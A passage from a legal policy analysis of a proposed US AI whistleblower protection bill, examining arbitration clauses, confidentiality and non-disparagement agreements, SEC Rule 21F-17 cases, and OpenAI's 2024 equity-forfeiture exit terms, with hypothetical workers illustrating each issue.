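In arbitration, the worker loses the right to a jury, and the evidence and decision usually stay private. Her right to appeal is also very limited. A court can set aside an arbitrator's award for reasons such as corruption, bias or misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded his powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add to the Federal Arbitration Act's list of reasons. Suppose an arbitrator finds that an AI company owes a researcher $600,000 in back pay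 but forgets that the bill doubles it. An appeals court would correct that mistake if a trial judge had made it, but most courts would let the arbitrator's award stand, and she would lose the other $600,000.

### Why courts enforce these clauses

The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud. It exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railway workers and other workers engaged in interstate commerce, but in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001) the Supreme Court confined this exemption to transport workers, so an AI engineer cannot use it.

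The leading employment case is *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991). Robert Gilmer's employer required him to register with the New York Stock Exchange, and the registration form contained an arbitration clause. The firm dismissed him when he was 62, and he sued for age discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that he had to arbitrate his claim. It reasoned that workers who agree to arbitrate keep their rights under the statute and change only who decides the claim. It also noted that Gilmer could still file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

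*CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012) shows how explicit Congress has to be to bar arbitration. Customers who said their credit card had a $300 limit and $257 in first-year fees sued under a consumer law. That law voids any waiver of a consumer's rights and requires companies to tell consumers that they have "a right to sue". The Supreme Court still sent the customers to arbitration, with one dissent. It held that the law gave consumers a right to receive that notice but not a right to go to court, and it quoted other laws in which Congress had expressly barred arbitration.

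A general ban on waiving rights is therefore unlikely by itself to keep a claim in court. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit applied this reasoning to section 4712 of title 41, the whistleblower law for federal contractors' staff. That law bars workers from waiving its "rights and remedies" by any agreement, but it does not mention arbitration. The court sent Robertson's retaliation claim to an arbitrator.

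### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred forced arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. It also created a separate claim for people who report securities violations, with double back pay and no need to go to the Labor Department first, but it included no arbitration rule for that claim.

The omission affected Boris Khazin, who reviewed financial products for TD Ameritrade. He told his supervisor that the pricing of one product broke securities rules. At her request, he calculated that correcting the price would save customers $2 million and cost the firm $1.15 million in revenue. According to Khazin, she told him to leave the price alone, and the firm later fired him over a billing irregularity that did not exist. He sued under Dodd-Frank, although he had agreed to arbitrate all disputes about his job.

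In *Boris Khazin v. TD Ameritrade Holding Corp, et al* (Fuentes, 2014), the Third Circuit sent Khazin's Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley's arbitration bar covers disputes "arising under this section", and the Dodd-Frank claim is in a different title of the U.S. Code. Khazin argued that an act as large as Dodd-Frank was bound to contain accidental gaps. Judge Fuentes thought Congress had deliberately left out a bar for these claims, because the same act had added arbitration bars in three other places.

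Daly's case shows how this distinction can split one worker's claims between court and arbitration. She told Citigroup's lawyers and personnel staff that her supervisor kept pressing her for inside information, and 12 days later the bank told her she was losing her job. She sued under Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley, and federal, state and city discrimination laws. She argued that the federal claims all arose from the same whistleblowing and should stay together in court. The Second Circuit held that judges must separate claims that can go to arbitration from claims that cannot, and sent everything except the Sarbanes-Oxley claim to an arbitrator. The Sarbanes-Oxley claim failed because she had complained to the Labor Department about two years after her dismissal, past the 180-day limit.

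Before *Daly*, a federal judge in Connecticut had reached the opposite result and kept a Dodd-Frank claim in court. *Regulating Culture*, an article in the William & Mary Law Review, calls the lack of a bar on arbitrating such claims a "puzzling omission". The Second Circuit acknowledged criticism of the unequal treatment but noted that Congress had not changed the law.

Employers adjust their arbitration clauses to the statutes. In *Jaludi v Citigroup*, the bank's 2009 handbook required arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley claims, while its 2011 handbook excluded disputes that "by statute are not arbitrable". If an AI company used the same exclusion, it would keep retaliation claims out of arbitration only if section 3(c) made them non-arbitrable, so a judge would still have to interpret the bill.

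### What "prior to seeking relief" could mean

On a broad reading, section 3(c) voids any clause that would keep a retaliation claim away from the Labor Department or a court. Gitau and colleagues appear to assume this reading. They list as one of the bill's strengths that companies could no longer use pre-dispute arbitration clauses to stop disclosures from surfacing, and they propose no change to the arbitration wording. Strictly, an arbitration clause does not forbid a disclosure, but it can hide the dispute that follows one.

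On a narrow reading of "prior to," the bill would void a term that makes a worker arbitrate or mediate before she goes to the Department or to court, but not a term that replaces court with arbitration. The second kind of term rules out a lawsuit instead of requiring arbitration before one.

Employers would support the narrow reading by comparing the bill with Sarbanes-Oxley. That law's non-waiver clause refers to "a predispute arbitration agreement" without mentioning timing, and a separate sentence provides that "no predispute arbitration agreement shall be valid or enforceable" if it covers a whistleblower dispute. The bill's drafters borrowed much of the clause but added the words about timing and left out the separate sentence. The laws that the Supreme Court quoted in *CompuCredit* as examples of clear drafting include a commodities law that contains the same sentence.

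The bill's general ban on waiving or altering rights might not fill the gap. An employer would cite *Robertson* and *Shearson v. McMahon* (1987), where the Supreme Court held that a similar rule in securities law did not guarantee investors access to a court. "Altered" is a stronger word than "waived", but *Gilmer* suggests that a change of forum leaves the right intact.

Workers have several good replies to the narrow reading. Under that reading, the bill would void a clause that delayed a lawsuit for a month of mediation but uphold one that prevented the lawsuit altogether, which would be odd. A mandatory arbitration clause also fits the bill's words naturally, since it requires the worker to arbitrate and never lets her seek relief in court first. And the word "including" shows that the arbitration language illustrates the general ban rather than limiting it.

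Section 3(b) also gives the worker an express right to sue and to have a jury, whereas the consumer law in *CompuCredit* required only a notice about suing. An employer could argue that the jury right belongs to "a party to an action," so a worker whose claim never reaches court has not lost it. That argument would be less persuasive here than in *Robertson*, because the AI bill mentions arbitration and plainly disfavors it.

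The sponsors' stated purpose does not settle the dispute, because a worker who must arbitrate her retaliation claim can still write to a senator. Courts would probably adopt the broad reading, mainly because the narrow one would make the ban nearly pointless. But some judges require an unmistakable command from Congress before they refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement, so a worker's lawyer could not promise her a jury trial.

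Even if the narrow reading prevailed, a whistleblower could probably still complain to the Labor Department, since the bill bars any agreement that requires arbitration before she does so. If the Department took longer than 180 days, she could keep her case there instead of suing. An administrative law judge could hear the case, and a federal appeals court could review the result. The process would be public, but there would be no jury.

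On either reading, the bill would stop employers from using compulsory mediation to delay workers past the filing deadline. For example, a contract might require 30 days of negotiation and then 60 days of mediation before any complaint, which would take up the entire 90 days a worker has to go to the Labor Department. A compulsory internal appeal panel would probably also count as an "alternative dispute resolution process". Workers could still choose mediation, which can settle a case cheaply.

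It is also uncertain who would interpret section 3(c). Many arbitration clauses let the arbitrator decide which disputes go to arbitration, and the Supreme Court generally enforces these clauses, as it did in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). An employer could argue that an arbitrator should decide whether the bill bars arbitration. Congress avoided this problem in its 2022 law on sexual harassment claims by giving the question to a court.

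Congress could resolve most of these doubts with a small amendment that deletes "prior to seeking relief under subsection (b)", adds Sarbanes-Oxley's separate sentence, and provides that a court decides whether that sentence applies.

### A contractor with three claims

Suppose a developer pays a freelance tester $10,000 a month under a contract that sends "all disputes" to arbitration. The company ends the contract on 1 March, a week after she tells a Senate committee about a danger it has ignored. She has a retaliation claim under the AI bill. She also says that she was an employee under state law and that the company owes her $18,000 in overtime. The contract promised 60 days' notice, which would have been worth $20,000.

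The notice claim would go to arbitration because it is an ordinary contract dispute. The overtime claim would too, even if state law let workers sue for wages despite an arbitration agreement. California had such a law, but the Supreme Court held in *Perry v. Thomas* (1987) that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode it. On the broad reading of the bill, only the retaliation claim would go to the Labor Department and then, if necessary, to court.

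The tester could not keep her other two claims out of arbitration by arguing that the whole arbitration clause is void. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Santoro v. Accenture Federal Services* (2014), where an employee who was not a whistleblower argued that Dodd-Frank invalidated his entire arbitration agreement because the agreement made no exception for whistleblowers. The tester's argument would be weaker than his, because section 3(c) protects only the rights in section 3.

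The tester would then have two cases about the same event. The arbitration could begin in March. If she complained to the Labor Department on 1 April and it made no final decision, she could not sue in federal court until 28 September. The arbitrator might therefore decide the notice claim first, and the company might argue in its defense that her work was poor. If the arbitrator agreed, the company would ask the federal judge to accept that finding in the retaliation case. In *Dean Witter v. Byrd* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts must send arbitrable claims to arbitration even if this splits a case, but that they can decide how much effect the award should have on the remaining claims.

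The longest delay would come from an argument about the bill itself. Suppose she sues in October and the company asks the judge to send the retaliation claim to arbitration too. If the judge refuses, the company can appeal at once, and *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) requires the judge to pause the claim until the appeal is over. If the ruling takes six months and the appeal takes a year, her retaliation case would not move forward until about 25 months after her dismissal. Daly waited longer. When her appeal ended, almost three years after she sued, the courts still had not considered whether Citigroup retaliated.

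If the judge instead sent the claim to arbitration, the tester would usually have to finish the arbitration before she could appeal. In *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a judge who compels arbitration must pause the lawsuit rather than dismiss it if either side asks for a pause. The tester would have no immediate right to appeal a pause.

Congress could keep the three claims together by copying the 2022 sexual harassment law. That law lets a worker avoid a pre-dispute arbitration clause for any "case" that relates to the harassment, and some courts have therefore kept her other claims in court. Employers would object that a worker could then avoid arbitrating a large wage dispute by adding a weak retaliation claim.

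### Should these disputes go to arbitration?

Employers can point out that the tester's case would be simpler if an arbitrator heard all of it. She would present her evidence once, to someone the parties could choose for technical knowledge, and might have a decision within about a year. Arbitration also keeps sensitive information private, which matters more in AI than in most industries. A public trial about weak security around a leading model could expose the weaknesses to people who want to steal it.

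*Regulating Culture* argues that employers who settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration deny the public information that would have emerged in open court. If three engineers at one company each lost their jobs after warning about the same model, and each case went to private arbitration, the public might never learn of the pattern. A judge can protect secrets without closing the whole case, for example by sealing only the exhibits that describe a security flaw.

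Workers also appear to do worse in arbitration. Alexander Colvin of Cornell University found in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) that employees won about 21% of the awards he examined, compared with about 36% of federal job discrimination trials. The figures are not directly comparable, because judges dismiss many weak cases before trial. But he also found that employees did worse against employers that used arbitration repeatedly, as a large AI developer might.

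Arbitration is easiest to justify when both sides choose it after the dispute has begun, because the worker then knows what her claim is worth and can ask a lawyer what she would give up. The bill may not allow even that, because it covers "any agreement" that requires arbitration first, while the separate sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley covers only pre-dispute agreements. If the tester agreed in April to arbitrate everything and then changed her mind, she could argue that her agreement was void. Few companies would accept arbitration that bound only them, so she would probably lose the option of a single, quicker hearing unless Congress limited the ban to pre-dispute agreements.

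## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill would make some confidentiality and non-disparagement terms unenforceable, but it would not ban companies from imposing them. A contract could still forbid staff to discuss the company's models with anyone outside the company, including Congress.

Suppose an engineer and a data analyst have both signed that contract, and both learn that managers have ignored evidence that a model helps users attack power grids. The engineer's lawyer tells her that the promise would not bind her here, and she writes to a Senate committee. The analyst reads his contract, believes the promise binds him and keeps quiet. He would have no claim, like an employee who obeys a handbook rule against contacting regulators, and no agency could fine the company for the wording he relied on.

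Even a direct warning might not violate the bill. Section 3(a) forbids threats made because of a lawful act "done by" the worker. If a manager hears that the analyst is thinking of writing to a senator and warns the analyst that the company would sue, the analyst has not yet done anything the bill protects. He would have a claim only if the threat was a response to something protected he had already done, such as raising the danger with his supervisor.

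### Do unenforceable agreements silence people?

The best evidence comes from interviews. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, spoke to four federal agencies and six organisations that deal with disclosures. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements deter people from reporting. They explained that courts would probably not enforce the broadest wording, but that employees may not know this. Two added that the cost of a lawyer, whom a worker may need just to find out what her agreement allows, also deters people.

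Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices fraud and anticompetitive conduct, said that some people with useful information refused to cooperate with its investigations, or cooperated only in part, because of an agreement. Others spoke to the commission only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreements required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

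GAO used its own judgment to choose the organisations and did not estimate how many workers stay silent, so its report cannot show how common the problem is. According to the report, only one of the four agencies brings cases against restrictive wording itself: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law. Except in settlements, the Labor Department's whistleblower office acts against an agreement only if an employer uses it to retaliate.

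### Rule 21F-17

The SEC's power comes from Rule 21F-17, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule bars any person from taking "any action to impede" someone from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. Its example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for some agreements that protect legal advice.

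The SEC first used the rule against contract wording in a case about KBR, an engineering firm. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. According to the SEC (2015), there was no apparent instance of KBR preventing an employee from talking to the agency. KBR still paid $130,000, without admitting or denying the charges, and changed the statement to tell staff that they needed no permission. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it also agreed to contact employees who had signed the old version since August 2011. That last step would matter most to someone like the analyst, because it would correct what he believed about his contract.

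Penalties have since grown. The largest, reported in the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), involved clients rather than employees. J.P. Morgan's securities arm regularly asked clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it paid them more than $1,000 to settle a complaint. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting the agency on their own initiative. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports, 11 of them in the previous fiscal year, according to GAO.

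The SEC has continued to bring these cases under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over severance agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains that the agreements let people take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower reward. The SEC treated the loss of the reward as enough on its own to impede whistleblowing.

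Employers have rarely challenged the rule in court. Companies have settled these cases, so no judge has decided whether wording like Foot Locker's impedes whistleblowers (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Some lawyers also doubt that Congress gave the SEC the power to adopt the rule. The National Law Review found one decision on this question, in which a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". If Congress wrote a similar ban into the AI bill itself, that objection would not apply.

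The rule already applies to AI companies, including private ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its severance agreements. But the rule protects only communications about securities violations. An engineer could probably rely on it if her company told investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skipped the tests, but probably not if the company built something dangerous and told investors nothing false.

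### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, about OpenAI's agreements. The letter followed a formal complaint and asked the agency to enforce its rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. *The Washington Post* obtained the complaint from a congressional source. A press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), calls the contracts illegal, but that was an allegation, not a finding.

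According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the letter alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required the company's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities. It also alleged that they kept violations confidential and made workers give up whistleblower rewards. The approval requirement resembles KBR's, and the surrender of rewards resembles Foot Locker's, so if the letter described the agreements correctly, the SEC had grounds to act.

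By the end of May 2026, the SEC had announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements. It does not normally reveal whether it is investigating, so this does not mean it cleared the company. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The complaint did have an effect in Congress. Senator Grassley, who had a copy of the complaint letter, wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators, and he introduced the AI bill ten months later.

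The bill would address only part of what the letter described. Under the bill, OpenAI could not have enforced the approval requirement against someone who reported an AI danger to the Justice Department, but it could have kept the requirement in its contracts. The bill creates no rewards, so the surrender of rewards would be a matter for the SEC alone.

### California's rule and the proposed amendment

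California's SB 53 goes further, although only for frontier developers and their safety staff. Such a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from making a report protected by the state's general whistleblower law. The developer therefore breaks the law by signing such a contract, even if it never tries to enforce it. The verbs "make" and "enter into" would have little purpose if, as a company might argue, a void promise did not "prevent" anything.

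SB 53 also requires developers to tell employees about these rights. They must either display a notice at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have her acknowledge it. The AI bill requires no notice. A covered employee in California can also ask a court to order the developer to stop a violation, and she can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

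Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban to the AI bill that follows Rule 21F-17. An employer could not impede, restrict or discourage protected activity, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict it. Because the test is how a worker could reasonably read the agreement, nobody would have to prove that it had silenced her. The word "maintaining" would extend the ban to contracts signed years ago. The wording would also cover a manager who threatens an analyst before the analyst has reported anything.

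The ban's effect depends on where it would go in the bill, which the proposal does not specify. Workers can complain to the Labor Department only about a violation of subsection (a), and the civil penalties that Gitau and colleagues want would also apply only to that subsection. If Congress put the ban anywhere else without adjusting those provisions, no one would have a clear way to enforce it. The penalties would matter more under the ban than in an ordinary retaliation case, because an analyst who kept his job has no lost pay to double.

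Employers could fairly object that the ban is too broad. The bill covers almost every business that pays someone for work, so a small accountancy firm with a standard confidentiality clause could break the law without having thought about AI. Congress could solve this by declaring a contract lawful if it contains a prescribed sentence, such as KBR's assurance that staff can go to the authorities without asking or telling the company. Employers are used to this kind of requirement. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has required them to describe a whistleblower exception in confidentiality agreements, and those who don't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if they sue the employee.

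### What a company could still enforce

Senator Chuck Grassley's office quotes him as saying that the bill "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements" or ending companies' rights to confidentiality. The table shows how the bill would apply to the same warning depending on who receives it, assuming the worker has signed both a confidentiality and a non-disparagement agreement.

| Who receives the warning | Protected under the bill? | Could the company enforce the agreements? |
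|---|---|---|
| A congressional committee or federal regulator | Yes | No |
| The worker's own manager | Yes | No |
| A state attorney general | Probably | Probably not |
| The worker's own lawyer | Not expressly | Probably not, if she is seeking legal advice |
| An outside safety researcher | No | Yes |
| A journalist or a conference audience | No | Yes, subject to state law |

The AI bill's text supports the reading that it protects reports to a state attorney general, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", whereas Sarbanes-Oxley specifies a "Federal" one. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state regulators and attorneys general, so they evidently assume that the present list excludes them. Even under the broader reading, the worker would still have to report a breach of federal law, a danger or a security lapse.

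In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press. Boeing had fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, for telling a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's auditing. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who causes information to reach Congress or a regulator, and that a newspaper story might lead one of those bodies to act. An AI worker who went to the press would have an even weaker argument, because the bill protects "providing" information and leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley's reference to causing someone else to provide it.

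State law sometimes limits these agreements. According to GAO, under California's Silenced No More Act, a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement cannot stop a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A former engineer in San Francisco could therefore tell a reporter that her company broke the law, but the act would not protect her if she said only that its lawful conduct was reckless.

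### Documents and the "lawful act" condition

A report should still count as a "lawful act" if it breaks a confidentiality agreement, just as it would if it broke a handbook rule. Disclosing classified information to someone without clearance is different because it is a crime regardless of the contract.

Taking documents causes more trouble than speaking from memory. An engineer who only describes a test has taken nothing, but a committee will want evidence, and she may email herself the test report before the company can lock her account. Sarbanes-Oxley has the same "lawful act" condition, and courts have reached different conclusions under it. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia refused to read Sarbanes-Oxley as permitting a former employee to take company documents in breach of contract.

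The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals, was more sympathetic to the employee in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011). Matthew Vannoy had raised concerns about the company's expense system and had sent himself confidential files, some containing other employees' Social Security numbers. The board did not treat his breach of company policy as decisive. It ordered a hearing on whether the files were the kind of information Congress meant whistleblowers to provide, and whether he had transferred them lawfully.

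The Sixth Circuit set out a more detailed test under Title VII in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), and its factors fit whistleblower cases well. A court considers how the employee got the documents, what they contained, whom she gave them to and why, how broad the employer's confidentiality policy was, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. Most of these factors would favor an engineer who sends a Senate committee one relevant report that she used in her daily work, but they would weigh against one who copies an entire shared drive. If the drive held the model's trained parameters, copying it might also be a security lapse of the kind the bill encourages people to report.

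Even if her report is protected, the company may claim that it would have fired her for the copying anyway. Records that it had dismissed others for emailing files home would support this defence. If colleagues had done the same and received only a reminder, the defence would probably fail.

Separately, section 1833(b) of title 18 gives a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret laws if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if she files any document containing it under seal. The section does not excuse breaking into a system to get the secret.

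The immunity in section 1833(b) covers reports of a suspected "violation of law". The AI bill counts a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation", but this does not make the failure illegal. Section 1833(b) may therefore not protect an engineer who sends a senator a secret test result because a lawful model is dangerous. The company could sue her under trade-secret law rather than for breach of contract, so section 3(c) would not obviously apply either. She would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

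Invoking the immunity also does not automatically get a trade-secret claim dismissed. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its offices and given them to his lawyer. The employee asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade-secret claim under section 1833(b). The judge refused because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or what the employee meant to do with them.

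### Public warnings as a last resort

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked for much more than the bill would give. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

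Gitau and colleagues would write a version of that last request into the bill. They would protect a public disclosure if the worker had already reported and nobody had acted within a reasonable period, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. They argue mainly that a worker whose warnings go unanswered now has to choose between staying quiet and losing all protection. They also suggest that public warnings could let the government regulate companies more lightly, since people would hear about dangers as they arose.

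Government staff in the United States already have some protection for direct public disclosure, so the claim that such protection is unprecedented is wrong for them. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money, which he thought dangerous. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect him, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. The AI bill takes its danger standard from that act but not its protection for disclosures to the press. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is closer to the proposed protection for public disclosure, and it covers private companies. It protects people who go public if their report has led to no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if the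 public is in imminent danger.

The strongest reason for secrecy in AI is security. An engineer who publishes prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon also gives them to people who want to build one. A Senate committee can check a report in private, so a mistaken report there does less harm than publication online, which a company cannot undo. Companies could also object that the last of the proposed conditions is too easy to meet, since many workers who distrust their managers could reasonably expect retaliation. A stricter version might require workers to report to a regulator first unless the danger was too urgent, and set a fixed waiting period, as the European directive does.

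Security is a much weaker justification for non-disparagement agreements than for confidentiality agreements. Someone can warn that a company rushed its safety tests without revealing prompts, vulnerabilities or code, which a confidentiality agreement would still prohibit her from disclosing. Congress could therefore bar companies from enforcing non-disparagement clauses against public statements about AI risks while letting them protect their secrets. Companies would lose some control over their reputations, but they could still sue former employees for defamation.

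### What companies have promised

Some developers have accepted part of this voluntarily. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage staff, candidates or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised that no such clause would stop anyone from revealing its existence. These commitments cover public criticism, which the bill does not, but they give no general permission to publish confidential information. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024 after the dispute over its agreements, says that staff may report to government agencies.

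In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later the AI Whistleblower Initiative was still running a campaign called Publish Your Policies. SB 53 does not require developers to publish the agreements their staff sign.

A published policy is also easier to change than a statute. If a company rewrites its policy after an employee has relied on it, she would have to persuade a court that the old version was a binding promise. She would be safer with the exception in her own contract, and an applicant can ask for this before signing.

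## Equity-forfeiture agreements at AI companies

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release and a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and told them they could lose vested equity if they refused. The threat of losing equity puts more pressure on people than the threat of a lawsuit, because a company can cancel equity without first proving damages, as it would have to in a suit for breach of contract. The former employee then has to find a lawyer to contest the cancellation.

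The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid some uses of equity-forfeiture agreements. It would do much less for someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign one became the best-known case.

### How OpenAI's terms worked

Piper (2024) first reported on OpenAI's agreement for departing employees in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May. According to a passage reproduced by the blogger Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

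Five days later, Vox published documents that showed how OpenAI could do this. OpenAI was then a private company valued at about $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity. They held "units", which a separate holding company administered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Under one clause, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Another let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. The company also had absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can sell their equity.

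When employees left, OpenAI sent them a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition. The exit papers contained the nondisclosure and non-disparagement promises along with a release of legal claims, though employees who knew of the condition might have expected only the release. In return, they were only allowed to keep units they had already earned.

The deadline was often shorter in practice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a company representative refused. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect his equity and that this was "true for everyone".

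One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him it could cancel his units and instead said he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned the units but had no practical way to sell them while the company stayed private. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

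Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to Time, and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the exit agreement, with nearly $2 million of equity at stake. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI in public, but by his own account he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

### The reversal

On 18 May Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox pointed out that Altman's signature was on the holding company's documents and Kwon's was on a separation letter.

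On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. CNBC, which saw the message, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The exception was mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

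The documents show threats to cancel equity but no actual cancellation. They also show that a promise not to cancel units was incomplete, because OpenAI could have left the units in place and refused to let their owner sell. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address people who refused to sign. The following month, OpenAI reportedly told staff that current and former employees could sell on equal terms.

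Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose these terms. Any other developer could propose similar ones.

### Exit terms since 2024

Much less is public about exit terms in 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had ended a vesting restriction for new hires. If equity starts to vest sooner, people who leave early have more to lose under a forfeiture term.

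The researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. The next day he publicly advised his former colleagues to sell shares if they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 of equity, which he could not sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further lock-up period had ended. Under a conventional schedule, no equity vests in the first year, so he would have left with none.

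Nothing in Roytburg's account suggests that OpenAI threatened Ho's equity because of what he said. Lock-ups are an ordinary restriction when a company lists on a stock market. But Ho had only just left and was criticising the company's valuation, not its safety, so his case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a safety critic.

A listing would also weaken the power in the 2023 documents to keep former employees out of tender offers, because they could sell their shares on the stock market instead. Google DeepMind's staff can already do this because their parent company's shares trade publicly. A contractual power to cancel vested equity could remain in force after a listing, at least for equity the company still controls.

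Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would not enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and it made a similar promise about new agreements in its 2025 policy. Neither commitment was specifically about equity. Anthropic employees also have a lot of equity at stake. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or about $245,000 to $317,000 a year before any rise in value.

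### Four people leave the same company

Suppose the bill is law and four people leave an AI company that uses OpenAI's old terms. Each has $2 million of vested units. The company cancels the units of anyone who refuses to sign its exit agreement or signs and then breaks it. All four receive the agreement after the bill takes effect, so the separate problem of agreements signed before enactment does not arise.

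| Person | What happens | Does the retaliation ban help? | Does the non-waiver clause help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Signs, writes to a Senate committee, loses her units | Yes | Yes, because the agreement is no defence |
| Analyst | Signs, criticises the company in a newspaper, loses his units | No | No |
| Tester | Warns her manager about a danger, then receives the exit papers | Only if the warning influenced how the company treated her | Partly |
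| Researcher | Reports nothing, refuses to sign, loses her units | No | Perhaps, in a lawsuit under state law |

#### The engineer who writes to Congress

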